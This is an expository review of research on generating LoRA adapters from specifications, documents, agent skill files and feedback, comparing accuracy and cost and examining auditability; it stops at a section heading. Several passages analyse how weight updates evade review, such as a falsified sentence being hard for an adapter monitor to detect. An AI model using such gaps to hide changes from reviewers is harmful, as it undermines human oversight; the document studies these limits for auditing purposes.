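In an experiment with images, Zhang and colleagues replaced the compiler with a model that accepts pictures but kept the text-only interpreter, which had to answer questions about diagrams it never received. They tested the pseudo-program and the prefix separately in an earlier version of the system, which generated a prefix for each attention layer instead of a LoRA. On chemical diagrams, the pseudo-program alone scored 0.4%, the prefix alone 36.4%, and the two together 36.5%. On circuit diagrams, adding the pseudo-program to the prefix raised the score from 18.1% to 24.1%. In both cases, most of the usable information about the picture reached the interpreter as numbers that no reviewer could read.

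### What the fine-tuning comparison shows

Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-0.6B without a compiler, using the same data and training budget. Full fine-tuning, which can change all of the model's weights, reached 58.40% on the filtered FuzzyBench set. The best of three ordinary LoRA adapters reached 52.10%. Program-as-Weights scored 73.78%, which is 15.4 points above full fine-tuning and 21.7 above the best LoRA adapter.

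The fine-tuned baseline here appears to be one model trained on all the functions in the training set, which then has to follow each new specification from its prompt. It resembles the multi-task adapter in the Text-to-LoRA experiments. The test specifications are absent from the training data, so these data could not have been used to fine-tune a separate model for each test function. The comparison therefore apparently doesn't show whether compiling a function works better than fine-tuning a model on examples of the one function that a user wants.

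The comparison is still informative as a test of whether the source text matters. Text-to-LoRA's separate adapters beat a single shared adapter by only 1.4 points, compared with 21.7 points here. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this gap. A model can often infer from a science question what kind of answer to give, but it can't infer from an email alone whether the user wants it classified, summarized or stripped of personal details.

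Some of the 15.4-point gain may also come from using a larger model to interpret the specification, rather than from delivering the result as weights. In Program-as-Weights, a compiler with 4 billion weights processes the specification before the interpreter runs, while the fine-tuned baseline has to both interpret the specification and carry it out with 0.6 billion weights.

### Compile by Training: about a minute of training for each function

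*Compile by Training* (Deng, Nie and Shieber, 2026), a later paper by three of the same researchers, provides something closer to the missing comparison. It starts from the fast compiler's adapter and trains it further for the one function. Two larger teacher models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, write training examples from the specification. For the email function, these would be emails labeled "immediate" or "wait". The standard setting uses 2,400 different examples and 100 steps of gradient descent. The interpreter stays frozen, and the finished function runs the same way as before.

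This method fine-tunes on examples that other models derive from the source text, so it is closely related to context distillation. Because each function now has its own training run, the result is no longer a compiled update in the strict sense.

Deng and colleagues tested it on FuzzyBench-Hard, a set of specifications for which the fast compiler had produced no exact matches. GPT-5.5 judged whether each output had the correct meaning, ignoring format differences that the specification did not rule out. The fast compiler scored 22.4%, and the further training raised this to 83.6%. Compilation time rose from 3.5 to 50.9 seconds on a high-end Nvidia chip, and the same job took 99 seconds on a slower one.

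The 61-point gain overstates the typical benefit, because Deng and colleagues chose the test set from the fast compiler's failures. On a representative sample, the fast compiler would start with a much higher score, leaving less room to improve. The judge, GPT-5.5, may also have biased the result. It wrote a third of the training examples, so if a specification is ambiguous, it may favor the interpretation used in those examples. A large bias is unlikely, though, because its verdicts matched the researchers' own labels in 97.7% of 128 cases. Even allowing generously for both problems, a minute of training evidently repairs many functions that the single forward pass gets wrong.

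Deng and colleagues report no run that starts from a blank adapter, so it is unclear how much the compiled adapter contributes to this. The teachers clearly affect accuracy, which in a separate set of runs was 74.6% when GPT-5.4-mini wrote all the examples and 85.1% when GPT-5.5 wrote a third of them. Deng and colleagues warn that a function may inherit its teachers' errors. Compilation also requires sending the user's specification to the teachers' providers, although later inputs stay on the user's computer.

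The extra training changes what an auditor can inspect. Gradient descent adjusts the adapter's weights directly, so the finished adapter may no longer be a mixture of the 64 bases, and checking it against them would no longer work. The teachers' examples do show, in readable form, how the teachers applied the specification. A reviewer could search them for a borderline email and find the label that the model learned. But the downloadable file doesn't include the examples, only the adapter, the prompt, the original specification and some technical details about the interpreter.

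When correctness is essential, Deng and colleagues recommend checking a function's outputs with ordinary code or letting that code make the critical decisions. In one of their demonstrations, a compiled function translates requests such as "jump twice, then dance" into a small command language for an animated figure, and the browser validates the commands before running them. The function produced the expected structure for 43 of 44 test instructions. The validator can reject a malformed command, but it would accept a well-formed one that makes the figure dance before jumping.

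## Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE: documents turned into weights

Documents give a cleaner test than specifications of what survives the conversion from text to weights. A document mostly states facts, so a model's answer about each one can be checked against the text, whereas people can disagree about whether a model complies with a specification. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) and *SHINE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) both presented weight generators for documents in February 2026. The first came from Sakana AI, the company behind Text-to-LoRA, and the second from a group centred at Peking University. Each generator processes a document once and outputs a LoRA adapter, which a frozen language model then uses to answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt. This frees room in the prompt, but it also means the document doesn't appear in prompt logs.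 According to *vSFT*, later work extends the approach to code repositories and to skills for AI agents.

### How each system processes a document

Doc-to-LoRA avoids the separate optimization run that context distillation needs for every document. It trains a generator H across millions of documents to approximate the result in one forward pass. Its loss is

L(φ) = E[ D_KL( p(y | x, c ; θ) ‖ p(y | x ; θ + H_φ(c)) ) ]

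Here c is a document, x is a question about it, and y is the frozen model's answer with the document in its prompt. θ denotes the frozen weights and φ the generator's weights. This is the context distillation loss averaged over many documents, so the generator learns to reproduce the prompted model's answers about a document, including the wrong ones.

The main experiments use Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion weights, as the frozen model. It processes the document, and the generator takes its activations from every layer. An attention mechanism condenses each layer's activations into eight vectors of 512 numbers, however long the document is. Each vector becomes one row of A and one column of B, with 11,520 numbers between them. The adapter changes one matrix in each of the 26 layers and has 2.4 million numbers in all. The system splits a very long document into pieces of up to 8,000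 tokens and adds up their updates, so five pieces give an adapter of rank 40 instead of 8.

Liu and colleagues regard this kind of compression as a bottleneck and designed SHINE to avoid it. SHINE appends a row of learned "memory" tokens to the document and runs both through the frozen model, here Qwen3-8B, with an extra trained adapter attached for this step only. The activations at the memory tokens, collected from all 36 layers, are the memory states. The number of memory tokens is

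M = rD / H

where r is the rank of the adapter, D the sum of the input and output sizes of all the matrices in one layer, and H the length of one activation vector. For Qwen3-8B this gives 8 × 75,776 / 4,096 = 148 tokens. The memory states then contain exactly as many numbers as the finished adapter, 21.8 million. A small transformer exchanges information among them, across tokens and across layers, and the system simply cuts its output into A and B matrices. In Doc-to-LoRA, the update to a layer depends only on activations from below that layer. SHINE also lets later layers influence earlier ones, as they do in backpropagation.

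The two systems also learn from different material. For Doc-to-LoRA, Charakorn and colleagues gathered 3.2 million texts, mostly educational web pages, and had a larger model write ten questions about each. Their slide for the ICML conference lists a bigger run, with 20 million texts and five question-answer pairs for each. SHINE's generator first trained on 6 billion tokens of text. In half the training, the adapted model had to reproduce the whole text from the adapter alone. In the other half, the generator received the text without its last 10% to 30%, and the adapted model still had to produce all of it. The generator then trained on question-answering with reference answers.

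The exercise with missing endings rewards the generator for producing weights that encode plausible content absent from the source text. This is reasonable training for a language model but less suited to a system for storing documents. It is an open question whether this training makes SHINE add facts to real documents.

### Accuracy, speed and memory

Charakorn and colleagues compared Doc-to-LoRA with ordinary context distillation on 100 passages from SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about short encyclopedia passages. Each score is the word overlap with the reference answer, as a percentage of the overlap the same model achieves with the passage in its prompt.

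| Method | Relative score | Time per passage |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the test question itself | 98.8% | 8.8 seconds |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 86.6% | 0.09 seconds |
| Distillation on 100 generated questions | 65.0% | 631 seconds |
| Distillation on 20 generated questions | 50.6% | 129 seconds |

Distillation on the test question serves only as an upper bound, because nobody knows the questions in advance. Doc-to-LoRA clearly outperforms the realistic versions of distillation, although Charakorn and colleagues expect distillation with hundreds or thousands of questions to overtake it. Training the generator took about five days on eight high-end Nvidia chips. The same chip time would distill roughly 5,500 passages at 100 questions each, so the generator saves computation overall only if it is used heavily. Sakana AI's *Instant LLM Updates with Doc-to-LoRA and Text-to-LoRA* presents this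 as the central tradeoff, with a large amount of computation done once so that each update takes little. But a different target model needs a new generator.

The memory savings are largest with long documents. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, distillation on 25 generated questions needed 60 gigabytes of extra memory per document. Doc-to-LoRA needed 4 gigabytes when it generated the layers one at a time and 12 when it generated them together. Answering a question took about 1 gigabyte of extra memory with the document in the prompt, compared with less than 0.1 with the adapter.

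SHINE is similarly fast. In a test with 15 questions per document, it made an adapter in 0.3 seconds and scored 55.6 out of 100 on word overlap, while fine-tuning a separate adapter for each document took 29 seconds and scored 33.0. Answering took 11.0 seconds, compared with 14.2 when the document was in the prompt. The table gives word-overlap scores for this test and three public benchmarks.

| Qwen3-8B with | 15-question test | SQuAD | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
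|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document in the prompt | 69.4 | 86.8 | 68.7 | 48.7 |
| SHINE adapter | 55.6 | 63.6 | 59.0 | 60.2 |
| No document | 23.2 | 22.0 | 26.9 | 27.8 |

The adapter scores higher than prompting with the full text on 2WikiMultihopQA, probably because SHINE's generator was trained on questions from that benchmark and learned what its answers look like. The prompted model had no such training. SQuAD gives a better idea of how much is lost by replacing the text with an adapter, because the adapter scores 23 points lower there despite the generator's training.

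*Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang et al., 2026) tested both systems on SQuAD passages. Doc-to-LoRA scored 66.8 and SHINE 56.8, even though SHINE's language model is about four times as large. The systems' models and training differ too much to attribute the gap to SHINE's design, but removing the bottleneck evidently has not solved the recall problem.

Doc-to-LoRA can also convey a request, at least roughly. Charakorn and colleagues left the passage in the prompt and gave the question to the generator instead. The model's answers contained 59% of the words in the reference answers, but those words made up only 4% of what it wrote. A model that restated the passage could get a similar result, so the numbers alone are weak evidence. The published examples are more convincing. In one, the model received the question of which team the Panthers had defeated only through its weights, and it wrote that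 they defeated the Cardinals.

### Where recall fails

Long documents are the most obvious difficulty. Liu and colleagues padded SQuAD passages with unrelated ones, and SHINE's score fell from 63.6 to 53.4 at about 500 tokens, 44.5 at 1,000 and 37.5 at 2,000. With the same text in the prompt, the score stayed near 85. A version of SHINE that processes long documents in pieces scored 32.7 on long HotpotQA documents, compared with 27.0 for the model with no document and 55.9 with the text in its prompt.

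Doc-to-LoRA reached 86% of the prompted model's score on 2WikiMultihopQA, but only 48% on MultiFieldQA and 53% on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers. Adapters made from long documents barely helped when the target model was Mistral-7B, and Charakorn and colleagues don't explain why.

These results differ sharply from Doc-to-LoRA's best-known one. In a test that hides a sentence containing a four-digit number in long filler text, Doc-to-LoRA found the number with almost perfect accuracy in texts of up to 40,000 tokens, five times the length Gemma can process. But every training example for that test asked for the same kind of number in the same words. The generator could learn to keep that one item and discard the rest, which wouldn't help when the questions aren't known in advance.

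Recall can also fail when a document contradicts what the model learned earlier. In *The Override Gap*, Cheng, Shi and Li (2026) gave Doc-to-LoRA documents with false or changed facts, such as that the capital of the United Kingdom had moved to Birmingham. They sorted 194 such conflicts by how strongly the unmodified model favoured the old answer. The adapted model gave the document's answer 68% of the time where that preference was weak and 16% where it was strong.

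Their explanation compares two margins. A language model gives each possible answer a score and picks the highest. Δ_prior is the lead that the old answer has in the unmodified model, and Δ_adapter is how far the adapter shifts the scores toward the document's answer. The document prevails when

Δ_adapter > Δ_prior

The generator was trained on documents regardless of whether they contradicted the model, so it learned to produce adapters of about the same strength every time. That strength is enough to override an obscure fact but not a famous one. Cheng and colleagues tested this explanation by scaling up the adapter in the layers where it was largest, and only when the unmodified model was confident of its answer. Accuracy on the most entrenched facts rose from 46.4% to 71.0%, and recall of new facts stayed at 97%. This is good support for the explanation. It also means one document can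 yield two different answers depending on a multiplier that isn't in the text. Organizations often issue documents to correct something widely believed, such as an old rule or price, and those corrections are the statements most likely to have no effect on the model's answers.

*Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of SHINE, in which the base model, the adapter and the prompt each held a different answer. The model followed the prompt in 57% of 3,268 cases, the adapter in 27% and its original knowledge in 9%. Swapping the statements in the prompt and the adapter hardly changed these shares, so a statement's location mattered more than its content. Anyone who can write to the prompt can therefore often override information from the document that is stored in the weights.

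The more serious problem is that the model rarely answered questions that required combining a fact from the adapter with one from its original training. Suppose a document says that an invented engineer works for Microsoft, and a user asks who founded the engineer's employer. Zheng and colleagues found that the model answered such questions correctly 0.25% of the time, and 3% of the time when the first fact came from its original training and the second from the adapter. It usually stopped at the intermediate answer, here "Microsoft". When one fact was in the prompt instead of the adapter, it succeeded in at least 80% of cases.

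With the first fact in the adapter and the second in the prompt, accuracy was 96%, but it fell below 2% when Zheng and colleagues added a parallel pair of facts about different people or things, linked by the same relations. The model had apparently been returning the only candidate that matched the kind of relation in the question, without following the link between the two facts. A reviewer who tested the adapter with one simple question per fact could easily have approved it.

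### What a larger generator improves

Some of these failures might disappear with scale. Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (July 2026) measured the effect of scale in *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, though on a different task. Their generators learned a fixed body of facts from Wikidata, a public database, rather than converting a new document in one pass. For each question, the generator normally received four facts, only one relevant, and produced an adapter for a frozen Qwen2.5 model, which then had to answer.

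They fitted the results with curves of the form L = a·x^b, where L is the loss and x the quantity they increased. Each doubling of x multiplies the loss by 2^b. The table converts their exponents into the percentage fall in loss per doubling. The new subjects are philosophy, linguistics and civil engineering, which were absent from training.

| What doubles | Familiar subjects | New subjects | New subjects, questions reworded |
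|---|---|---|---|
| Generator width | 6.4% | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| Generator depth | 5.9% | 6.4% | 2.9% |
| Facts supplied per question | 5.4% | 5.2% | 1.9% |
| Target model, generated adapter | 14.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| Target model, fine-tuned adapter | 15.9% | 9.9% | 5.6% |
| Target model, full fine-tuning | 15.9% | 11.9% | 4.7% |

A larger generator helps steadily but slowly, and a larger target model helps more. Results on reworded questions improve least in every row. If the fitted curve held indefinitely, halving the loss on reworded questions would take about 28 doublings of the generator's width, compared with about ten for familiar questions. The largest generators already had around 2.5 billion weights, more than the 1.5 billion in the model they adapted.

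Dhankhar and colleagues emphasize that on new subjects and reworded questions, loss falls faster with generated adapters than with fine-tuning as the target model grows. This is encouraging for generated updates, but their loss can still be higher at a given model size. On familiar subjects, the fitted curves put the loss for a 1.5-billion-weight model at about 0.61 with a generated adapter, 0.56 with a fine-tuned adapter and 0.47 with full fine-tuning.

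Adapter size also matters. Doubling Doc-to-LoRA's rank from 8 to 16 raised its relative SQuAD score from 81.4% to 89.6%, so some of the missing recall is probably due to limited adapter capacity. Liu and colleagues found that SHINE reproduced text better with higher ranks and more layers, with no sign of levelling off.

It is less clear whether scale helps a model combine a fact from an adapter with one from elsewhere. Dhankhar and colleagues used questions that involve chains of one to four facts. The generator received only one fact from each chain, so the model had to get any others from its original training or from what the generator had already learned. But the fitted curves pool short and long chains, so they do not separate progress in combining facts from progress in recalling them.

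### Adapters that point the same way

Yang and colleagues looked at the adapters themselves. They generated one for each of a set of SQuAD passages and, for comparison, fine-tuned separate adapters on the same passages. They then wrote out each complete update BA, across all layers, as one long vector x and computed two quantities:

‖x‖ = √(x₁² + x₂² + …)

cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

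The first is the norm, which measures the overall size of a change. The second is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two changes regardless of size. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

| Adapters | Target model | Average norm | Mean cosine similarity between passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHINE | Qwen3-8B | 209.4 | 0.888 |
| Fine-tuned on the text | Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 0.001 |
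| Fine-tuned on questions | Qwen3-8B | 6.1 | 0.025 |
| Doc-to-LoRA | Gemma-2-2B | 30.2 | 0.144 |
| Fine-tuned on the text | Gemma-2-2B | 5.6 | 0.005 |
| Fine-tuned on questions | Gemma-2-2B | 3.5 | 0.014 |

Fine-tuned adapters for different passages have almost nothing in common, like the adapters in Text-to-LoRA's training library, but SHINE's are nearly parallel. One can write each adapter as x = s + d, where s is the same for all documents and d depends on the document. If SHINE's adapters have similar norms, their mean cosine of 0.888 implies that s accounts for about 89% of the squared norm. The norm of s is then about 197 and that of d about 70. For Doc-to-LoRA, the same calculation gives 11 and 28, so most of each adapter is specific to its document.

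The role of s is unknown. It plausibly holds whatever helped with every training document, such as giving short answers and treating each question as being about the document. Charakorn and colleagues suspect that their own generator learned a similar assumption about questions.

The shared part would also explain why performance drops when several adapters are added together. Adding two SHINE adapters doubles s, and Yang and colleagues found that the SQuAD score fell from 56.8 with one adapter to 12.2 with two and zero with five. Dividing the sum by the number of documents raised the scores to 44.3 for two and 29.2 for five. Their own method, which combines the generator's internal representations before they become weights, scored 50.2 and 39.8. Even with this method, a model carrying two documents recalls each of them less well than a model carrying one, so testing two adapters separately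 reveals little about how they behave together.

The geometry can be interpreted in two ways for auditing. Both interpretations are inferences, because Yang and colleagues studied the geometry to merge adapters, not to inspect them.

Optimistically, a developer could check s once for all updates. Averaging several hundred SHINE adapters would give a good estimate of s, and the developer could attach that average to the model and run every available behavioural test on it. Fine-tuned adapters can't be checked this way because they have no common part worth testing. The check would be incomplete, because a neural network is not linear and d may act differently alongside s than it would alone.

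The other reading is that s makes d, the part that matters, hard to detect. Adapters from two unrelated passages have a similarity of 0.888, so a monitor that compared whole adapters would find little difference between a correct document and one with a falsified sentence. Subtracting s first would sharpen the comparison but still leave 21.8 million numbers with no known translation back into sentences. The norm of d is also large, at about 70, or eight times that of an entire adapter fine-tuned on the same text, although a large norm need not mean a large change in behaviour. This second reading seems more important for SHINE, because a reviewer mainly wants to know what a particular document changed, and that information is in d.

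## Agents whose skills and corrections are written into weights

A language-model agent issues a command, receives the result and then chooses the next command. Developers often give agents skill files, documents of a few hundred to a few thousand words that explain how to handle one kind of task. The file normally stays in the prompt at every step, which takes a lot of computation over a long task. *LatentSkill* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, June 2026) and *Parametric Skills* (Zhao, He and colleagues, June 2026) describe weight generators trained to turn the file into an adapter instead. In November, a team at Alibaba applied the idea to corrections in *vSFT*. When their agent fails a task, a supervisor writes down what went wrong, and a generator turns the criticism into a new adapter for the next attempt.

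### How a skill file becomes an adapter

Both skill compilers first learn to store text and then learn to act on it. Yu and colleagues collected about 171,000 skill files from GitHub. Their generator receives a file, sometimes with the end missing, and the adapted model has to write out the whole file. The next stage uses records of a stronger "teacher" agent at work. The generator receives the skill file s, while the adapted model receives only the history h of the task so far and has to predict the teacher's next output y*:

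L(φ) = −Σₜ log P( y*ₜ | hₜ ; θ + ΔW_φ(s) )

As in earlier systems, θ denotes the frozen weights and φ the generator's weights. One adapter has to work for the whole task. This stage uses only eight skill files, five for household tasks and three for searching. The main tests use the same eight, so they measure performance on new tasks with familiar skills.

Zhao and colleagues start from SHINE's generator and a collection of 106,000 skill files. They found that SHINE tends to lose the parts of a file that matter most. On longer files, its prediction error was 13% higher for code than on a broader mix of files, but 57% higher for behavioural instructions. Their first stage therefore adds a second term to the loss, which gives extra weight to code, procedures and instructions in the ratio 1:2:3:

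L = 0.75 L_whole file + 0.25 L_key passages

The generator then trains on 115,000 examples of skills in use, and finally on 12,700 records from OpenCode, a program that lets a language model edit and run code.

The extra term raised the average score only slightly, from 38.4 to 39.7 out of 100, when a language model graded the files that the adapted model wrote back. A score between 25 and 49 on this scale means that an answer has only superficial or secondary details. The adapted model evidently cannot write out much of a skill file, though it may still act on parts it cannot recite.

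### Results against a skill in the prompt

Both groups tested their agents on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating an object and putting it on a shelf. Zhao and colleagues also used SkillEval, a set of 100 computer tasks that each require one to three skills. The table gives success rates for ALFWorld and average scores for SkillEval. The fine-tuned adapter is a single adapter for all tasks, trained on examples of agents at work.

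| Test and model | No skill | Skill in the prompt | One fine-tuned adapter | Compiled skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentSkill, ALFWorld, familiar rooms, Qwen3-8B | 43.6 | 52.9 | 45.0 | 74.3 |
| LatentSkill, ALFWorld, new rooms, Qwen3-8B | 47.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 69.4 |
| Parametric Skills, ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 75.9 | 91.2 | 93.4 |
| Parametric Skills, ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-4B | 26.6 | 24.5 | 82.1 | 90.2 |
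| Parametric Skills, ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 57.3 | 63.5 | 94.5 | 95.3 |
| Parametric Skills, SkillEval, Qwen3-8B | 43.6 | 42.5 | 53.0 | 48.9 |
| Parametric Skills, SkillEval, Qwen3.5-4B | 58.6 | 57.8 | 61.4 | 57.8 |
| Parametric Skills, SkillEval, Qwen3.5-9B | 60.2 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 63.1 |

Compiled skills clearly beat prompting on ALFWorld and save computation, with LatentSkill's agent processing 64% fewer prompt tokens. But the compiled agents had been trained on household tasks and the prompted agents had not, so comparing the compiled agents with the fine-tuned adapter is more informative, as it was for Text-to-LoRA. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the adapter achieves nearly all of the gain on two of the three models. On Qwen3-8B, the compiled skills beat the adapter by six games out of 274.

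LatentSkill's much larger lead over fine-tuning is probably due partly to a weak baseline. Yu and colleagues' fine-tuned adapter barely improved on the unmodified model, while Zhao and colleagues' adapter, trained on different data, raised the same model's score by 35 points on the same games. Prompting results differ almost as much between the two studies. Zhao and colleagues' prompted Qwen3-8B solved 75.9% of the games, more than the 72% that LatentSkill's compiled skills solved across both sets of rooms.

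Compiling helped much less on SkillEval, which is closer to real work, and it made no difference on Qwen3.5-4B. The benchmark also can't show whether the adapter preserved the skill file, because the agents did about as well without any file as with one in the prompt.

Li and Chen (2026), in *SKILL2STEER*, ran a more direct test by compiling the wrong skill file for search questions. Their generator shifts the model's activations between layers instead of changing its weights. The model answered 46.6% of questions correctly with the right file and 47.9% with a file from a different kind of task. They report the same pattern for weight adapters. An activation shift of equal size in a random direction gave no improvement, so the trained direction matters even though the particular document does not. The trained shift made the model search first and then answer in a few words, which is most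 of what these questions require. Li and Chen tested only search questions on one model, and they expect the document to matter more where skills differ in factual content.

LatentSkill includes a small version of this test on household tasks. The unmodified model solved 16 of 31 games that involve examining an object under a lamp. It solved 21 with an adapter compiled from the skill file for those games, and 19 with one compiled from the file for moving objects. The wrong file therefore produced three of the five extra wins. The results on WebShop, a simulated online shop not used in training, are better evidence of generalization. LatentSkill scored 23.9 there with new skill files, compared with 10.3 for the unmodified model and 6.7 with the skill in the prompt. Nobody appears to have tried the wrong file in WebShop, so general practice at acting as an agent might explain this gain too.

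Even with the right skill file, wording affects performance somewhat. When Yu and colleagues paraphrased the household skills, LatentSkill's success rate in familiar rooms fell from 74.3% to 67.9%, while the prompted agent's fell by only 2.2 points. A reviewer who rewords a skill file ought to test the agent again, even if the edit isn't meant to change the task.

### Turning a skill up or down

An operator can multiply a finished adapter by a strength α before adding it to the model. Setting α to 0 removes the skill, and 1 applies the adapter as generated. Yu and colleagues tried nine values on ALFWorld and found that average success rose and then fell:

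| Rooms | α = 0 | Best value | α = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 43.6% | 74.3% at α = 0.6 | 22.9% |
| New | 47.0% | 70.9% at α = 0.5 | 8.2% |

The agent worked best at about half the generated strength. At 20% above the generated strength, it did far worse than with no skill at all. The headline result for familiar rooms equals the best result in this sweep, so it may slightly overstate the agent's performance. The best strength also differs between tasks. In new rooms, the success rate for heating tasks was 22 points lower at a strength of 0.6 than at another setting.

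Yu and colleagues describe this as continuous control. The average over many games does change gradually, but individual behaviours may not. The average would still form a smooth curve if each game switched from failure to success at its own threshold. Li and Chen found an abrupt switch when they varied the strength of their activation shifts. At a quarter or half of the trained strength, the model still wrote about 2,200 characters per step and answered no better than before. At full strength, it wrote 45 characters per step and accuracy rose by eight points. At one and a half times the trained strength, it wrote 5,790 characters per step and accuracy collapsed. An operator who halves a skill's strength as a precaution could therefore halve its average effect or eliminate it.

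### Combining skills and comparing adapters

Real tasks often need several skills, and the simplest way to combine them is to add their adapters. Yu and colleagues added the adapter for moving objects to the one for examining them, then tested the result on the 31 examining games. It solved 20, one fewer than the examining adapter alone. Joining the two skill files and compiling the combined text solved 19. The best method split the files into parts, compiled each part separately and included the parts common to both files only once. It solved 25 games, including all 21 that the examining adapter had solved alone.

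It makes sense to count the common parts once because, as with SHINE, adding two adapters at full strength nearly doubles the component they share, and a single adapter already fails at 1.2 times its strength. But the evidence for the method is weak. Four extra games out of 31 could be luck, and in the main experiments the model solved 24 of the same games with the examining skill alone, presumably at a different strength. The test also omitted the games for moving objects, so it can't show whether the combined adapter kept both skills.

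Zhao and colleagues compared methods on the SkillEval tasks that need two or three skills, and joining the texts before compiling worked best:

| Method (Qwen3-8B) | Score |
|---|---|
| Join the texts, then compile | 50.9 |
| Compile separately, then join the adapters' factors | 47.0 |
| Compile separately, then average the adapters | 44.3 |
| No skills (calculated from the published subscores) | 44.5 |

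Averaging the adapters was no better than leaving the skills out. This contradicts LatentSkill's result for joined texts, probably because Zhao and colleagues trained their generator on a wider range of tasks. Joining the texts also helps with review, because it leaves one document describing the combined update, which a reader can check for contradictions. Adding adapters leaves two documents, neither of which mentions the interaction.

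The similarity between two adapters only roughly indicates how similar their texts are. Yu and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.98 between adapters for the same kind of task and 0.91 between household and search adapters. Adapters for finance, writing and programming also formed separate groups, although the generator had no subject labels. However, the programming adapters averaged only 0.78 with one another. Two programming adapters can thus be less similar than a household adapter and a search adapter, so no fixed threshold separates related texts from unrelated ones.

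Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026), in *From LoRA to Language*, examined adapters from LatentSkill's public generator. Adapters for different skills had an average similarity of 0.88, almost the same as for SHINE's document adapters. After the researchers subtracted the average adapter from each one, 11.6% of the squared size remained, and the remainders of any two adapters were essentially unrelated. These remainders were enough to match each of 37 adapters to its own skill file among 237 candidates. However, recognizing a known file is much easier than working out the contents of an unknown one, and it would not reveal that one instruction had been altered.

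### One round of correction in vSFT

vSFT stands for "verbally supervised fine-tuning", but no gradient descent takes place while the agent is working. In the main experiments, the agent is Qwen3-4B, and the weight generator has Doc-to-LoRA's design and starts from its trained weights. Suppose the agent has to put a clean tomato in the microwave. One round goes as follows:

1. The generator receives the general instructions, some worked examples and any earlier feedback, and turns them into an adapter.
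2. The adapted agent attempts the task. Its prompt contains only the task and the history of the current attempt.
3. If it succeeds, the process stops. If it fails, the supervisor receives the record of the failure, along with a successful record from another task, and writes feedback.
4. The feedback joins a list that keeps only the most recent entries. The generator compiles a new adapter from the updated list, and this replaces the old one.

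In symbols, the weights at attempt t are

θₜ = θ + h_φ(p, F, Mₜ)

where p is the general instructions, F the worked examples, Mₜ the feedback list and h_φ the generator. Each adapter starts again from the original weights θ, so errors in the weights do not build up from one attempt to the next.

The supervisor in these experiments is a language model that writes feedback in two parts, a reusable skill and a diagnosis of the particular failure. In the basic version, the supervisor is Qwen3-4B, the same model as the agent.

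To train the generator, the developers first ran agents with the feedback in their prompts and kept the successful attempts. The generator then learned to produce adapters that led to the same actions without the feedback in the prompt. This training was essential because a generator that stores facts reasonably well can still make an agent much less successful. Doc-to-LoRA's original generator gave success rates near zero. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, SHINE's generator cut Qwen3-8B's success rate on ALFWorld from 57% to 19%, even after brief extra training.

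With up to ten attempts per task, vSFT solved 92.7% of ALFWorld games. Reflexion, an established method that keeps the feedback in the prompt, solved 78.8%, or 83.1% after ordinary fine-tuning of the agent. On WebShop, vSFT succeeded on 49.0% of tasks and Reflexion on 30.8%. The extra attempts do not explain the whole gain, since an agent trained by reinforcement learning reached only 85.8% on ALFWorld with nine attempts.

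It is less certain that the content of the feedback caused the improvement. Any new adapter changes the agent's behaviour, and a different approach sometimes succeeds by chance. Given Li and Chen's result with wrong skill files, the obvious check would be to compile feedback from an unrelated failure, but the developers don't appear to have done so. They tried 12 supervisors on WebShop, from Qwen3-4B to much larger models. Success ranged only from 49% to 56%, and the larger models were not always better. Either the small model's feedback is already adequate or its details matter less than one would expect.

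### Whether corrections last, carry over and do damage

By default, vSFT gives each failed task its own adapters, so corrections don't carry over to the next task. Within a task, when the feedback list is full, the oldest entry drops off and the next adapter no longer reflects it.

To make the corrections permanent, the developers merged the adapters from all the successful tasks in one part of a benchmark and tested the merged adapter on another part. On both ALFWorld and WebShop, it clearly outperformed the standard system's first attempt. Including a written summary of the feedback in the prompt for every task hardly helped. Corrections can therefore carry over to new tasks of the same kind. The generator also seems to have learned something more general about following instructions. After training only on ALFWorld, it turned formatting instructions for data files into adapters that made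 a model follow the format more reliably than putting the same instructions in the prompt did.

Zhao and colleagues accumulate experience differently. After a rejected attempt, their system revises the skill file and compiles it again. On single-skill tasks this raised the average score from 46.9 to 53.2. When a solution passes a check, the system adds that task's adapter Δ to a permanent one, G:

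G_new = 0.9 G_old + 0.1 Δ / ‖Δ‖

Each skill's share of G halves after about seven more accepted tasks. With G in use, the score rose further to 56.5, but results varied by about three points between runs, so the rise may be due to chance. Taken literally, the formulas give G almost no effect. G has a norm of at most 1, and the system multiplies it by 0.05 before adding it to the current task's adapter. By comparison, SHINE's adapters for the same model have an average norm of about 209. Zhao and colleagues call these experiments small-scale and list interference between accumulated skills as an open question.

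One experiment gives an idea of the damage a vSFT adapter can do elsewhere. The developers compiled the household instructions and examples into an adapter, without any corrections, and ran the model on SCBench, a benchmark of tasks with very long texts. They wanted to find out whether stored computations remain usable after a change of adapter, but their results also show how the adapter affects unrelated work:

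| Task | No adapter | Household adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a value in a long list | 54.6 | 12.4 |
| Following a chain of references | 40.0 | 19.5 |
| Finding a particular number | 28.3 | 6.5 |
| Learning from many examples | 70.7 | 37.4 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 17.8 | 64.3 |
| Average of all 13 measures | 44.3 | 38.6 |

The average fell by less than six points, but some abilities mostly disappeared and one score more than tripled. Part of this may be a change in answer format, since a correct answer can be marked wrong if it isn't in the expected form. But a reader of instructions for a household game would not expect them to leave the model unable to look up values in a list. Removing the adapter restores the original behaviour, so the harm is limited if the adapter runs only on household tasks. An adapter merged permanently into the model would need the same test, and the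 developers report none.

### Plain-language corrections as a tool of oversight

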